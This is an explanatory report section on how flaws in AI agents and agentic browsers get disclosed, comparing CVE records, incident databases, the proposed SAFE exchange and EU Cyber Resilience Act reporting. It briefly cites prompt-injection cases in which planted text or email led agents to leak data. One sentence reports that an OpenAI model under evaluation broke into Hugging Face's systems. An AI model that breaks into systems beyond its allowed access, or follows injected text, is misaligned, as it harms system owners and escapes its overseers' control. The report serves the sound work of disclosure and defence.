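Even when a vendor accepts a report of a flaw, other companies and the public may never hear about it. Four kinds of record can make the information more widely available.

| Record | Who files it | What prompts it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | The vendor or another authorised organisation | A flaw in a particular product | Anyone |
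| Public incident database | Editors, the public or software that reads the news | An event in which AI caused or could have caused harm | Anyone |
| SAFE, a draft scheme | Participating organisations | A security incident or near miss involving AI | Participants in confidence, then others as general guidance |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act notification | The product's manufacturer | An exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | Public authorities |

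A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public reference number for one flaw. Its record names the product and the affected versions, describes the flaw, and links to further information. A company's security staff can use the record to check whether their version is affected and whether they need to update. The flaw Koi found in Claude's Chrome extension suits this format because any given version of the extension either has the flaw or does not.

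Failures that vary from run to run fit poorly into the CVE system. Vendors can assign CVE identifiers to them, as Microsoft did in 2025 for a flaw that let an attacker extract data through its Copilot assistant by sending an email (CVE-2025-32711). But a record would need to account for changes a vendor makes to a model or classifier on its servers without changing the version number on the user's computer. It would also need to explain what "affected" means for an agent that fails only some of the time.

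Suppose an attack works in 12 of 20 runs before an update and 6 of 20 after it. The update may have halved the success rate, but if it had changed nothing, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in nine. A useful record would therefore include the number of runs and successes, the date, the model, the product's settings and the user's task. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) notes that AI failures depend on the setting in which people use the system, that retraining can change the system's behaviour, and that outsiders can rarely determine the cause of a failure from what they observe.

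Incident databases avoid some of these problems by recording events instead of product versions. They can show that similar failures keep happening, but their entries need careful reading. An OECD monitor that collects news about AI has an entry on Zenity's Black Hat presentation, titled *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches*. The AI-generated text calls the attack a proof of concept, but it also describes the harm as "realized, not just potential" and classifies the case as an incident. An estimate of the number of victims based on such entries would therefore include a demonstration. The OECD warns that the monitor's entries do not represent its official views.

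Companies may also know of failures that never reach the news. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggested a way for them to share those failures in confidence. SAFE stands for Shared AI Findings Exchange. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the proposal, published on 4 August, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The proposal came weeks after an OpenAI model under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* says the aim is to turn incidents and near misses into information others can act on.

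Reports of near misses would be especially useful for web agents. If a classifier stops an injection at the last step, no user loses anything and no news story appears, but another vendor's agent might not stop the same attack. SAFE could warn other vendors without publishing a description that criminals could copy.

Companies may hesitate to take part, or may share less, because the draft offers no legal immunity. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* contrasts the draft with the US aviation safety reporting system, in which NASA removes names from reports and the people who file them receive some protection from penalties. Under SAFE, regulators and injured parties keep their legal rights, which protects victims but means that the session records a company preserves for others to learn from could become evidence against it. Cybersecurity Dive also found it unclear how widely the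 AI industry would adopt the guidelines.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing, because a system built for all three may serve none of them well. SAFE is mainly for sharing lessons. European Union law now separately requires reporting.

### Whether the EU's reporting duty reaches agentic browsers

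Until recently, companies mostly disclosed vulnerabilities by choice (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected hardware and software to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available, and one on a severe incident is due within a month.

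The duty very probably covers agentic browsers sold in the EU. Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline* says the law applies to software-only products and the remote data processing they depend on, and that it lists browsers as "important products". A browser with a built-in agent is still a browser, and an extension is also software. The model that runs the extension from the vendor's servers looks like remote data processing. Coverage is less certain for a cloud browser used only through a website, because the law covers products and does not automatically include every online service.

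Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that manufacturers have this duty regardless of when a product first went on sale, and even after support has ended. For example, OpenAI could still have to report a vulnerability in its discontinued Atlas browser if it learned that criminals were exploiting it.

However, most of the failures in the public record would not trigger a report, because a researcher's demonstration in a test account is not active exploitation by an attacker. A vendor might also argue that an agent's general tendency to follow planted text is a known limitation and not a vulnerability, but the law's definition seems broad enough to cover it, since it includes any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. If criminals used an injection, the reporting deadlines would start only once the vendor knew.

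The deadline for the final report depends on when a corrective measure becomes available, which is hard to determine if a vendor responds to an exploited injection by training its next model to resist it somewhat better. Regulators would still receive the early warning and the 72-hour notification, but these are not public, so outside researchers may not learn that an attack they demonstrated has been used against real people.
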